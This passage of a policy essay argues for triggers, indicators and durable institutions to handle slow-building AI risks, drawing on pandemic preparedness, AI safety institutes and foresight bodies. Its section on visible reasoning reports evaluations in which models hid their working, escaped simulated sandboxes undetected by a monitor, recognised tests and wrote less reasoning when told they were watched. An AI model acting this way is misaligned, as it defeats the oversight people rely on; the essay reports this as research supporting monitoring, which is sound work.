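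- In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards for the first time, as a precaution. Eight days earlier it had narrowed the security requirement for that level, so that it no longer covered some insiders with access to the systems that handle its models.
- In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, meaning models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations.
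- In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back more capable models unless adequate safeguards were in place, and promised published safety goals and regular risk reports instead. It argued that if one company paused alone, less careful rivals would take the lead.

Most of these thresholds concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where a single incident could be catastrophic. Public testing has a similar emphasis. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two models that broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, which an earlier model had never managed. A test like this has a clear pass or fail, but nobody can run an equivalent test for the slow weakening of human oversight.

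Proposals for governments also tend to tie triggers to sudden failures. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the think tank Chatham House, recommends crisis powers with "pre-defined trigger conditions". It lists dependence on a few providers as a systemic risk, but the danger it describes is several providers failing at once. A trigger for that would go off on the day of the failure, after the dependence had grown for years.

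The main exception is AI research done by AI. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its "High" threshold for self-improvement at a model that helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for months, would reach the "Critical" level. The fixed baseline is valuable because automation can increase too gradually for a company to notice.

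### What officials could measure

| Slow-building risk | Possible indicator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a few providers | Share of essential services that can't run without one supplier | Different suppliers may rely on the same model or data centre |
| Decisions without human review | Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Reviewers may be more careful when they expect a test |
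| Automation of AI research | Time to a given improvement, compared with 2024 | More computing power also speeds up progress |
| Loss of visible reasoning | Hardest problem a model solves without writing out its working | A model that can hide its reasoning may not do so in practice |

Financial regulators in the EU already have a trigger for acting on dependence on technology suppliers. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and insurers to keep registers of their technology contracts. Supervisors use these registers to identify suppliers that the financial system could not easily replace, and can then inspect those suppliers and make recommendations. In November 2025 they named 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The same method could cover AI in hospitals, courts and benefit offices if they had to keep similar registers.

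The quality of human review is harder to measure, because approval records don't show how carefully anyone read the work. A rising workload is a rough warning sign. At the company where software changes outpaced reviewers, each reviewer ended up with about twice as much to check. Planting a few known errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch would test their attention more directly.

The loss of visible reasoning has the best data. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI systems to check both the reasoning and the actions for signs of trouble. AISI uses the term "monitorability" for the extent to which such monitors can catch a system. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found most frontier models fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. In May 2026 AISI warned that oversight was likely to erode unless developers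 and governments intervened. On 2 December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its tests of models before release. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take the student about six minutes. According to the article, AISI also asked models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an AI system can do, while a monitor watched only their actions.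 When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape, it succeeded undetected 45 percent of the time, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

The 45 percent figure counts only the runs in which the model tried to escape. It refused in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and the models still struggled to keep specified content out of very long reasoning. These results show what models can do when instructed, but they don't measure how often models hide anything in ordinary use.

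Visible reasoning already has an indicator and an independent body to measure it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, with an outside evaluation by AISI. But there is no agreed threshold, and no minister or company has to do anything when a reading gets worse. AISI's regular report on trends in frontier AI has the same gap. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the report is not meant to make policy recommendations.

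Suppose officials had set one threshold at 15 minutes, to begin a review, and another at 30, to restrict a model's use. A jump from six minutes to 40 would have crossed both on the same day, leaving no time for the review. When an indicator changes with each new model, officials need to know its value before release and have a response ready.

### Why triggers fail

People who know how they will be measured can change their behaviour for the measurement, as banks do in December. AI adds an unusual version of this problem, because the model being tested may recognise the test. According to 凤凰网, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release evaluation. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. Surprise inspections and data from ordinary use make it harder to adjust behaviour for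 a test, but neither eliminates the problem.

Whoever sets a threshold may also move it once it becomes inconvenient. Changes can be reasonable, since early thresholds are often guesses and testing improves. Anthropic gave public reasons for its changes, but outsiders can't easily tell better judgement from convenience when the company that benefits makes the decision. An independent body could approve changes, or publish readings under both the old and new definitions for a few years.

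False alarms reduce trust in an indicator. If a yearly indicator has a 5 percent chance of crossing its threshold by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 40 percent. Requiring two high readings in a row cuts that to about 2 percent, if the errors are unrelated. It also delays the alarm by up to a year, which is acceptable for lost skills but dangerous for a capability that can jump with the next model. False alarms are also easier to forgive when the response they trigger is modest, such as a public review.

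Some harms have no agreed measure. A clinic can count how many growths its doctors find without AI, but a judge's ability to reason through a case or a citizen's independence of mind is much harder to score. Officials may measure what is easy and gradually forget the rest. The label they give a problem can also affect how closely they watch it, as it did with Ebola in 2014. A ministry that files dependence on AI under "procurement" may never connect it with national resilience.

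People can also get used to an alarm. WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014, and *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* lists it as "2014–present". Polio is still worth the effort, but an emergency that lasts for years gives a minister no particular reason to act this week. Triggers for slow risks need further steps to take if the first response fails, and a date on which someone must either end the alarm or raise its level.

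### An illustrative trigger for dependence on one supplier

The design below is an illustration with invented numbers, and no government has adopted it. It covers dependence on a single AI supplier because this risk is fairly easy to measure.

| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of essential public services that can't keep up a minimum service for three days without a given AI supplier |
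| Who measures | The national audit office, which tests 400 randomly chosen services a year without advance notice |
| Review threshold | 25 percent for any one supplier |
| Action threshold | 35 percent, confirmed by a second sample within six months |
| Who must act | A named minister |
| Response at 25 percent | Within 90 days, the minister publishes a plan or reasons for not having one, and parliament debates it |
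| Response at 35 percent | Services can't sign or renew contracts with that supplier until they pass a test of working without it |
| Way out | Parliament can suspend the contract rule for a year at a time, by a public vote |
| Changing the thresholds | A new law, with a year's notice |

In the invented country from the earlier example, 20 percent of essential services depend on one supplier, and the share rises by 2 percentage points a year. The true share passes 25 percent in the third year, at 26, and 35 percent in the eighth, at 36. An alarm set to go off only when the share rises by 5 points in one year would not go off at any point in this period. If the minister's plan halves the growth from the fourth year onwards, dependence reaches 35 percent in the twelfth year, which gives services four more years to prepare.

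A sample of 400 services has a margin of error of about 4 points at these levels. It can't reliably detect a 2-point rise in a year, but it can show when the share is well above or below a fixed threshold, such as 25 percent. If the true share is 20 percent, a single sample has less than a 1 percent chance of showing 25 percent or more. Near the threshold, the result could fall on either side. If the true share is 24 percent, a high result would trigger the review early, which would do little harm. If the true share has passed 25 percent, a low result would probably delay the review by a year.

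The tests would be the most expensive part. An audit office can't switch off a hospital's software for three days, so it would have to use duplicate systems, or shorter tests at quiet times, and estimate the rest. The auditors would also need to trace each product to the model and data centre behind it. Otherwise, a service could improve its reading without reducing its dependence by switching to another supplier that runs on the same model. Managers might give up useful AI tools to pass the test, so the minimum service should be modest, such as paying benefits on time or keeping an emergency ward open.

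## Money and staff that last after a crisis has passed

A warning achieves little if the people who would act on it have lost their jobs or funding. Much pandemic preparation, such as running laboratories, training people to trace infections and storing protective equipment, seems dull between outbreaks. Think Global Health, a health policy publication, quotes a 2017 World Bank report that called the usual approach "one of panic and neglect". Governments and donors spend heavily during a serious outbreak, then stop paying for preparedness once news coverage fades. Voters rarely reward preparedness, so politicians lose little by neglecting it.

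### Three decades of preparedness funding

*Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* reports that international donors gave $52.6 million for pandemic preparedness in poorer countries in 1990 and $477.4 million in 2019. All the study's own figures are in 2021 prices. It also cites an earlier analysis of the years around the West African Ebola epidemic. That analysis used different methods, so figures in the table are best compared within each row.

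| Outbreak | Before | Peak | Afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ebola in West Africa | $0.18 billion (2013) | $1.01 billion (2015) | $0.48 billion (2017) |
| Covid-19 | $0.48 billion (2019) | $1.05 billion (2020) | $0.79 billion (2021, preliminary) |

After Ebola, donors cut preparedness funding by more than half within two years, but it remained well over twice its level before the epidemic. The share of their health funding spent on work that benefits many countries at once, such as vaccine research and disease surveillance, rose from 23 percent in 2013 to 29 percent in 2015, then fell to 24 percent in 2017 (Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus*).

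Donors spent a quarter less on pandemic preparedness in 2021 than in 2020, even though the Covid emergency was not over. Over the same period, their spending on the health response to Covid rose from $16.0 billion to $21.8 billion, so that in 2021 they spent about $28 on the response for every dollar on preparedness. A high-level panel of the G20, a group of large economies, had asked for an extra $15 billion a year to prepare for future pandemics. Donors could evidently find that much in an emergency, but in 2021 they spent only about 5 percent of that amount on preparedness. Preparedness spending had still not exceeded its 2020 peak by 2023, according to *Trends in development assistance for health* (2024), from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington.

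These figures are less precise than they look because researchers found the relevant projects by searching aid databases for phrases such as "outbreak response". The totals also depend partly on how the researchers classified WHO's budget, since WHO distributed $4.7 billion of the $6.0 billion that donors gave between 2000 and 2021.

Total health aid fell much further after Covid, from $84.0 billion in 2021 to $64.6 billion in 2023, which was still about a third more than in 2019 (IHME's *Financing Global Health 2023* (2024)). By 2025 it was down to $39.1 billion, the lowest in more than 15 years, according to IHME estimates in Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). Think Global Health (2025) attributes most of that year's fall to a 67 percent cut by the United States.

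The OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) projects that health aid from the main donor governments will be 29 to 46 percent lower in 2026 than in 2024. The projected cuts are 46.6 percent for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 53.5 percent for Uganda, the two countries that the new Ebola outbreak had reached by May. Nearly 80 percent of the money for pandemic preparedness and response in low-income countries comes from abroad, so their governments will struggle to replace the lost aid.

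Not all of this decline is due to neglect. Donors no longer needed to buy billions of Covid vaccine doses, and a fall in response spending is expected when an emergency ends. ONE Data's *The troubling hidden trend in health aid* reports that funding for the agencies in the joint international Covid response fell from $17.8 billion in 2020–21 to $138.9 million in the six months to March 2023. The American cuts of 2025 were part of a deliberate retreat from foreign aid, and more attention to pandemics might not have prevented them.

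More money does not guarantee better preparedness either. Traditional measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity, did not meaningfully predict how well countries came through Covid. Trust in government was more closely related to infections and vaccine uptake. IHME contributors to Think Global Health conclude that money for preparedness has to go to plans that people can carry out.

Steady funding can achieve more than the same amount spent in a burst. Suppose a laboratory costs one unit a year and its staff need two years of training before it is useful. A country with 40 units could run four laboratories for ten years, and all four would be working from the third year. If it ran 16 laboratories during a two-year panic instead, it would have 8 units left, enough to keep one open for the next eight years. It would close the other 15 just as their staff finished training, leaving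 it with a quarter of the working capacity for the same total spending. The numbers are invented, but any service that depends on experienced people has the same problem.

### American money and offices

In 2004 the US Congress created Project BioShield to buy medicines and vaccines against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies had little reason to develop an anthrax vaccine when the government was the only likely buyer and might lose interest before the product was ready. So Congress set aside about $5.6 billion in advance, to last ten years.

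The guaranteed money kept a market open long after the anthrax letters of 2001 had left the news. But Congress later took back or moved more than $2 billion, some of it to research and pandemic influenza preparations. The funding also did not ensure that companies would deliver a product. In the first large contract, the government agreed to pay VaxGen $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, but it cancelled the contract in 2006 after the company missed a clinical trial deadline.

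When the advance funding ended in 2013, Congress authorised a further $2.8 billion over five years but went back to deciding each year how much to provide. It gave the programme $255 million in each of 2014 and 2015, less than half the original average of about $560 million a year. Funding then recovered, and the five-year total came to about $2.2 billion, or 80 percent of what Congress had authorised. The programme survived, but companies could no longer count on a set amount several years ahead.

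The White House's own pandemic staff had weaker protection. After the West African Ebola epidemic, Barack Obama's administration set up a directorate for global health security and biodefense in the National Security Council, which advises the president. In May 2018 the directorate's head, Timothy Ziemer, left as John Bolton, Donald Trump's national security adviser, merged it into one that also dealt with weapons proliferation. Officials who defended the change said, reasonably, that the experts and their work had moved to the new team, but the White House no longer had a senior official working full-time on pandemics. No law required the directorate, so Bolton didn't have to ask Congress. Joe Biden restored it in 2021.

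In December 2022 Congress passed a law creating the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which it tried to make harder to remove than its predecessor. The office opened in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired general and doctor, and grew to about 20 people. Most of them left after the change of president in January 2025, and by the middle of the year the office had almost no staff. It still existed in law, and abolishing it would require a vote in Congress, but a president could get much the same result by leaving its posts empty.

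### Bodies with many funders

Governments and foundations back the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine research. Its founders launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2017, when memories of Ebola were fresh. On 23 January 2020, a week before WHO declared an emergency over Covid, CEPI announced funding for three vaccine projects, including one with the American company Moderna. It could move quickly because it already had staff and money. Although CEPI is independent, it still has to raise funds. In 2022 it wanted $3.5 billion for its next five years, but its main pledging conference raised only about $1.5 billion.

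The Pandemic Fund, which governments launched in November 2022 with the World Bank as host, gives multi-year grants to low- and middle-income countries. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues) lists the fund's priorities as disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. Donors pledged about $2 billion at the start, and the first two rounds of grants came to $885 million. The Independent Panel's *Financing Pandemic Readiness* (2025) estimates that another $10–15 billion in international money is needed, a figure that earlier expert reviews gave as a yearly sum. On that basis, several years of pledges to the fund covered at most a fifth of one year's need.

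The Pandemic Fund is unusual in paying for work before an outbreak. Fan and colleagues catalogued 31 ways of financing pandemic work from abroad and found that 23 were for the response. Many were loans that a country can draw on only after an event such as a declared emergency. The World Bank's earlier Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility sold bonds and insurance that would pay out when an outbreak met certain conditions. Covid met them only at the end of March 2020, two months after WHO declared an emergency. The facility then provided about $196 million, and the World Bank did not renew it.

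The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's job was instead to tell governments how well prepared they were. WHO and the World Bank set it up in 2018 with a group of political leaders and experts. In September 2019 it warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and that the world was not ready. Covid emerged within months. The Board had identified the danger clearly, but it could not make governments respond and had no money to offer them.

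The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) published its last annual report in May 2026. In *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), the Board concluded that a decade of investment had not kept pace with the rising risk of pandemics. Mpox vaccines reached affected low-income countries almost two years after the outbreak began, compared with 17 months for Covid vaccines. The Board asked for a permanent independent body to track pandemic risk, because its own mandate ends in 2026.

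Like the Board, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat is due to close soon. It tracks whether the world could have vaccines, tests and treatments within 100 days of a new threat, and its mandate runs only until 2027, according to Health Policy Watch's *Geopolitical risk is undermining global pandemic preparedness*. In September 2025 the two bodies and their partners sent out a survey on what should replace them (The Independent Panel's *The current state of Pandemic Prevention Preparedness and Response monitoring* (2026)). Closing dates can stop bodies from outliving their purpose, but these two will close while the risk they monitor is, in their own judgement, growing.

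### What protected them

| Device | Main protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BioShield's advance fund | Ten years of money | Lasted its full term, minus more than $2 billion |
| White House directorate | The president's support | Lost its separate status after about two years; restored in 2021 |
| White House pandemic office | A law | Opened in 2023 and had almost no staff by mid-2025 |
| CEPI | Many funders and pledges for several years | Has operated since 2017, with less money than it wanted |
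| Pandemic Fund | Many funders, with the World Bank as host | Has operated since 2022, on a small scale |
| Monitoring Board | A mandate from WHO and the World Bank | Closes in 2026 after eight years |

Money set aside in advance has the best record in this group. Congress could have taken back BioShield's whole fund but left more than half of it alone, perhaps because companies had planned around it. The law on the White House pandemic office protected only the office's existence, because a president has wide discretion over White House staff. CEPI had neither a law nor a guaranteed income, but no single government could close it.

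The six cases suggest that work on a slow-building risk needs more than one kind of protection. A law can stop a government from quietly abolishing an office, and a multi-year budget makes it harder to leave the office without staff. If both fail, funders outside the government can keep some of the work going. Six cases are too few to show which protection works best, especially since they differ in other ways. CEPI and BioShield paid companies and laboratories, which then had a reason to defend them, whereas the Monitoring Board mainly produced criticism.

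Protected money can also keep a government preparing for an outdated danger. BioShield bought products against anthrax, smallpox and radiation, none of which helped directly against a coronavirus. Lawmakers who fund work on a risk for ten years therefore need to set a date, perhaps halfway through, to review whether that risk is still the right priority.

### Britain's plan for the wrong disease

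The UK's National Risk Register had listed pandemic influenza among the most serious risks since its first edition in 2008. Britain had done well by the usual test of attention. It had a written strategy and stockpiles, and international comparisons ranked it among the best-prepared countries.

In July 2024, the UK Covid Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The national strategy, from 2011, covered only influenza. It was based on the assumption that a new virus would spread whatever the government did, so it was mainly a plan for coping with illness and death and included little on preventing infections. Officials had given little thought to mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or the effects of a lockdown. When Covid arrived, ministers largely abandoned the strategy.

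The risk register had encouraged this narrow view. The 2017 edition estimated that an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people, but that an outbreak of another new infectious disease might kill up to 100, so planners had no reason to put much effort into preparing for the latter. A risk assessment can thus lead planners to neglect a danger if it gives precise estimates for the wrong scenario.

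Exercises had also shown some of the gaps. In February 2016, health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in Exercise Alice. They found that they needed to work on quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment. That October, about 950 people rehearsed an influenza pandemic for three days in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise produced 22 recommendations, of which officials had completed only eight by June 2020.

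From 2018 the UK government moved staff from pandemic planning to preparations for leaving the EU without a deal. Some of the no-deal work helped later, for example by improving knowledge of medicine supplies. But nothing protected the budget and staff for pandemic work, so the government diverted them to a more urgent problem.

Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with governments publishing the findings within three months and an action plan within six. She also recommended a permanent, independent statutory body to assess and advise on preparedness. The government held a large national exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. The number of its lessons that officials have acted on a few years later will be a better test than the exercise itself.

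AI is already on Britain's list of chronic risks but, judging by this history, being listed may achieve little. A ministry could hold an exercise in which an AI supplier fails for three days, write down 20 sensible lessons and then move the team to other work. It could also prepare for the wrong scenario, such as a sudden cyberattack, and overlook that staff are forgetting, over several years, how to work without the software.

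### A treaty waiting for its annex

The WHO Pandemic Agreement shows how fast governments can make binding law in response to a shared crisis. They agreed to negotiate it in December 2021, while Covid was still filling hospitals, and aimed to finish by May 2024. They adopted it a year late, in May 2025. The committee vote was 124 to none, with 11 abstentions (CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*).

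To reach agreement, countries left the hardest bargain to an annex, which will set out how they share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, and what they receive in return from the vaccines, tests and medicines that companies develop using this material. Poorer countries want firm commitments because they waited longest for Covid vaccines. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is complete. WHO (2026) announced on 1 May 2026, shortly before the annex was due, that negotiators needed more time, possibly until May 2027. Mara suggests in *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* that firmer promises in the main agreement would probably have made the annex easier to settle.

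In November 2026 governments recommitted to the new date (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). If they meet it, the agreement will open for signature more than seven years after WHO declared the Covid emergency. It will then need 60 ratifications to take effect.

Support has also become harder to gather. UN leaders used a September 2026 meeting to try to keep the possibility of another pandemic on the global agenda (ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026)). They hoped to adopt a non-binding declaration by consensus, but the United States and a few other countries objected. The General Assembly passed it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions (Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026)). The wide margin shows that most governments still care about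 the subject, at least when their support commits them to nothing.

Governments changed an existing treaty faster. They amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not objected. The amendments were more modest than the new agreement and did not have to settle who gets vaccines, but they still suggest that governments worried about AI should look first for laws and institutions they can extend. A new AI treaty that took seven years to reach signature would apply to systems very different from those it was written for.

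### What protects the AI institutes

Governments created the main public AI safety bodies during the surge of interest after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. None has yet existed as long as BioShield's fund lasted. The bodies differ greatly in funding and legal protection.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2023, as a government taskforce | 2023, in the Commerce Department | 2024, in the European Commission |
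| Basis | A decision by ministers | A decision by the department | The EU AI Act |
| Money | About £66 million a year (2025) | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) | About €46.5 million in start-up funding |
| Changes of name | Three by February 2025 | One, in June 2025 | None |

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, then became the Frontier AI Taskforce, the AI Safety Institute and, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute. Ministers said at the time that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff, far more than most governments could assemble for such work. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised in late 2024 to make it a legally independent body, but no bill followed in 2025. Much like the White House directorate before 2018, the institute has been protected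 mainly by political support, in its case from successive ministers.

The American centre has survived a harder test. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute just after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left the following month. The institute kept its place in government by taking on a new purpose in June, when the department renamed it and told it to work on standards, national security and American competitiveness. There was also less money to cut, since its 2024 funding from Congress was less than an eighth of what the British institute later received each year.

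The EU AI Office has the firmest legal basis. The AI Act gives the Commission, which acts through the AI Office, the job of supervising general-purpose models, and removing that job would require a new EU law. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but the Act sets no minimum number for AI safety, and the Commission could move some of them to other duties. The American pandemic office lost its staff even though it also had a basis in law.

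All three bodies spend most of their effort on dangers that could appear suddenly. The British institute's 2025 research agenda lists six areas of risk: cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science, crime, autonomous systems, the resilience of society and AI's influence on people. The last two cover much of the slow-building risk. The institute has studied how many people turn to chatbots for emotional support, and in 2024 it announced £8.5 million in grants for research on making society more resilient to AI. The grants equal about 13 percent of one year's budget but run for longer than a year. The institute's work on whether models still reason visibly also concerns a gradual loss of oversight, so counting topics or grants understates its attention to slow-building risks.

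The American centre's 2025 instructions are to test mainly for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, and to track the adoption of foreign AI systems. That tracking could reveal growing dependence on foreign suppliers but not on American ones. In Europe, the code of practice that the AI Office oversees requires developers of the most capable models to assess four dangers: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation could build up slowly. The four do not include lost skills or dependence on a few providers, although the code also calls for developers to look for other risks to society.

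The institutes have practical reasons for these priorities. A small technical team can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge before its release, but measuring whether doctors are losing a skill takes years of hospital data, which a health ministry or a university may be better placed to collect. But if the institutes leave slow risks to others, someone has to make sure those others have the money and staff to work on them.

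A government that wanted lasting work on slow-building AI risks could combine the protections that held up best in pandemic policy. A law would set out an institute's duties and require it to publish how many of its posts were vacant, so that nobody could leave it understaffed without the public knowing. A budget for at least five years would let it hire people for studies that take that long, and a review halfway through would check whether it was studying the right risks. Part of the money would be reserved for slow-building risks, because urgent testing can always absorb more staff when a new model comes out. A tenth of the British institute's 2025 budget would be £6.6 million a year, which could pay for a larger team than the White House pandemic office ever had.

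## Foresight units and guardians of future generations

A standing foresight unit is a permanent office or committee that studies long-term risks and reports them to decision-makers. Unlike an AI institute, it doesn't have to test each new model. Some countries have also appointed a guardian of future generations, an official who speaks for people too young to vote or not yet born. Several of the best-known of these bodies have closed, and there is little evidence that the others change government decisions, even though they seem well suited to handling slow-building AI risks.

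### Four routes from a finding to a decision

The Finnish parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993, during a severe recession, and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are MPs from across the parties. Once every four-year term, the government sends parliament a report on the long-term future. The committee questions experts and drafts parliament's response, which the whole chamber debates. FDSD, a British charity that works on democracy and sustainable development, notes that the committee plays no part in proposing or scrutinising laws. It chooses its own subjects, assesses new technology for parliament and advises other committees if they ask.

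The committee's influence therefore depends heavily on what its members do elsewhere. An MP who learns about a risk through its work can raise it in the finance committee, or act on it later as a minister. Jyrki Katainen, who chaired the Committee for the Future in the mid-2000s, became finance minister and then prime minister.

Singapore's foresight unit, the Centre for Strategic Futures, opened in 2009 and has belonged to the Prime Minister's Office since 2015. Its staff look for early signs of change and write scenarios, a method Singapore's defence ministry had borrowed from the oil company Shell. Senior civil servants discuss the results, and ministries use the national scenarios in their own planning. No law obliges anyone to respond to the centre, but its readers include the officials who prepare decisions for the cabinet.

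A 2015 Welsh law requires around 50 public bodies, including the Welsh government, to consider the long-term effects of what they do. An independent Future Generations Commissioner, who serves for seven years, can review how a body makes its decisions and recommend changes, but cannot block a decision. The body must publish a response. If it rejects a recommendation, it has to explain why and say what it will do instead, much as British ministers must answer the Climate Change Committee.

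The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to help it understand new technology. When a congressional committee asked for a study, a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, decided whether to approve it. OTA's staff then worked with outside experts, often for a year or more, and published policy options without choosing between them. The committee could use the report to question officials or write a bill. OTA produced about 750 studies before it closed.

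### How five bodies closed or shrank

Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995. Republicans had won control of Congress the previous November on a promise to shrink the federal government, and they wanted to start with Congress itself. OTA cost about $22 million a year and had no large group of voters behind it. Critics said that its reports took too long and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives also resented its sceptical studies of Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so OTA still exists on paper, as does the White House pandemic office, which has no staff.

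Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a former judge, Shlomo Shoham, to run it. He could demand information from ministries and give his opinion on bills in areas such as health, education and the environment. He could also hold up a bill by asking for time to prepare that opinion. A delay of a few weeks can be a serious threat to a government trying to pass a law before a deadline. When Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, parliament did not replace him, and in 2010 it abolished the post. Members had complained about the cost and about an unelected official interfering in their work.

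Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He investigated complaints from the public, and he could call on companies to stop damaging the environment and challenge official permits in court. Two years later the Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority, enough to write a new constitution. From January 2012, a single ombudsman replaced four separate ones. A deputy now speaks for future generations but has fewer staff and less independent power than Fülöp had.

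The merger also abolished the separate ombudsman posts for data protection and for minorities, so Fülöp's powers may not have been the main reason for it. EU law requires a data protection ombudsman to be independent, and in 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that Hungary had broken that law by ending the ombudsman's term early. The ruling came too late to save his job, but Fülöp's job had no comparable outside protection.

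In 2025 the US government ordered the closure of two foresight offices without a vote in Congress. One was the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which opened in 1973 and compared the long-term military strength of the United States with that of other countries. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, ran it for 41 years. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its closure on 13 March 2025. Lubin (2025), in *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan*, reported that its civilian employees would move to other "mission critical positions". Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, had long criticised the office as wasteful.

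Hegseth seems to have wanted an office he could direct more closely. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reports that his memo also asked for a plan, due within 30 days, to rebuild it in line with his priorities. He restored the office later that year with a smaller budget. In August 2026 the Department of Defense (2026) still listed the director's post among those it had abolished or reduced in rank.

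The Strategic Futures Group belonged to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. Its main task was to write a report on global trends every four years. In August 2025 the director, Tulsi Gabbard, abolished the group. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* accuses it of breaking professional standards and of using a draft of the 2025 report to promote "a political agenda" that conflicted with the president's priorities. Former officials told *The New York Times* that the group was abolished because the report's findings on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

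Outsiders have not seen the draft and cannot judge its quality, but under both explanations the group's findings were unwelcome to the president. The closure was also part of a much larger reduction. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees in February and would have about 1,300 after the reorganisation. Gabbard also told the intelligence agencies' research arm to work on near-term problems instead of long-term concepts, so the change went beyond one disputed report.

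### Whether anyone acted on their advice

A foresight unit or guardian can survive for decades without affecting a decision, so its age is weak evidence of its influence. Wales has the most systematic evidence, because its future generations law requires the auditor general to examine how public bodies apply it. The auditor general's 2020 report, *So, what's different?*, examined one piece of work at each of the 44 bodies the law then covered. It found examples of longer-term thinking, but also bodies that needed to do much more to prevent problems and involve the public. A committee of the Welsh parliament took evidence the following year and also found progress too slow. The auditor general's next report, *No time to lose*, followed in 2025.

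These audits show well whether an organisation has changed its methods, but they can't easily show whether people will be better off in 2050 or what the organisation would have done without the law. The law's effect on the best-known Welsh decision is also hard to isolate. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it even though a planning inspector had recommended it. Drakeford cited its cost and environmental damage. Howe's objections probably made his decision easier to defend, but the road's price of well over £1 billion might have been enough to stop it without them.

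The Welsh law is also hard to enforce in court. In 2019 a judge refused to let parents use it to challenge a school closure, and described its duties as deliberately vague and aspirational. The commissioner therefore relies mainly on persuasion and on the embarrassment public bodies face if they have to publish a poor answer.

Finland's committee has attracted more academic interest. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio studied it in *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (2020), using interviews and parliamentary documents. They described it as unusually cooperative across party lines but with little direct effect on legislation. Members may cooperate partly because they rarely have to vote on anything that costs money. At least eight parliaments now have a committee for the future, including those of Chile, Iceland and Lithuania. Other countries clearly like the idea, but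 copying a committee is also an easy way to appear interested in the long term.

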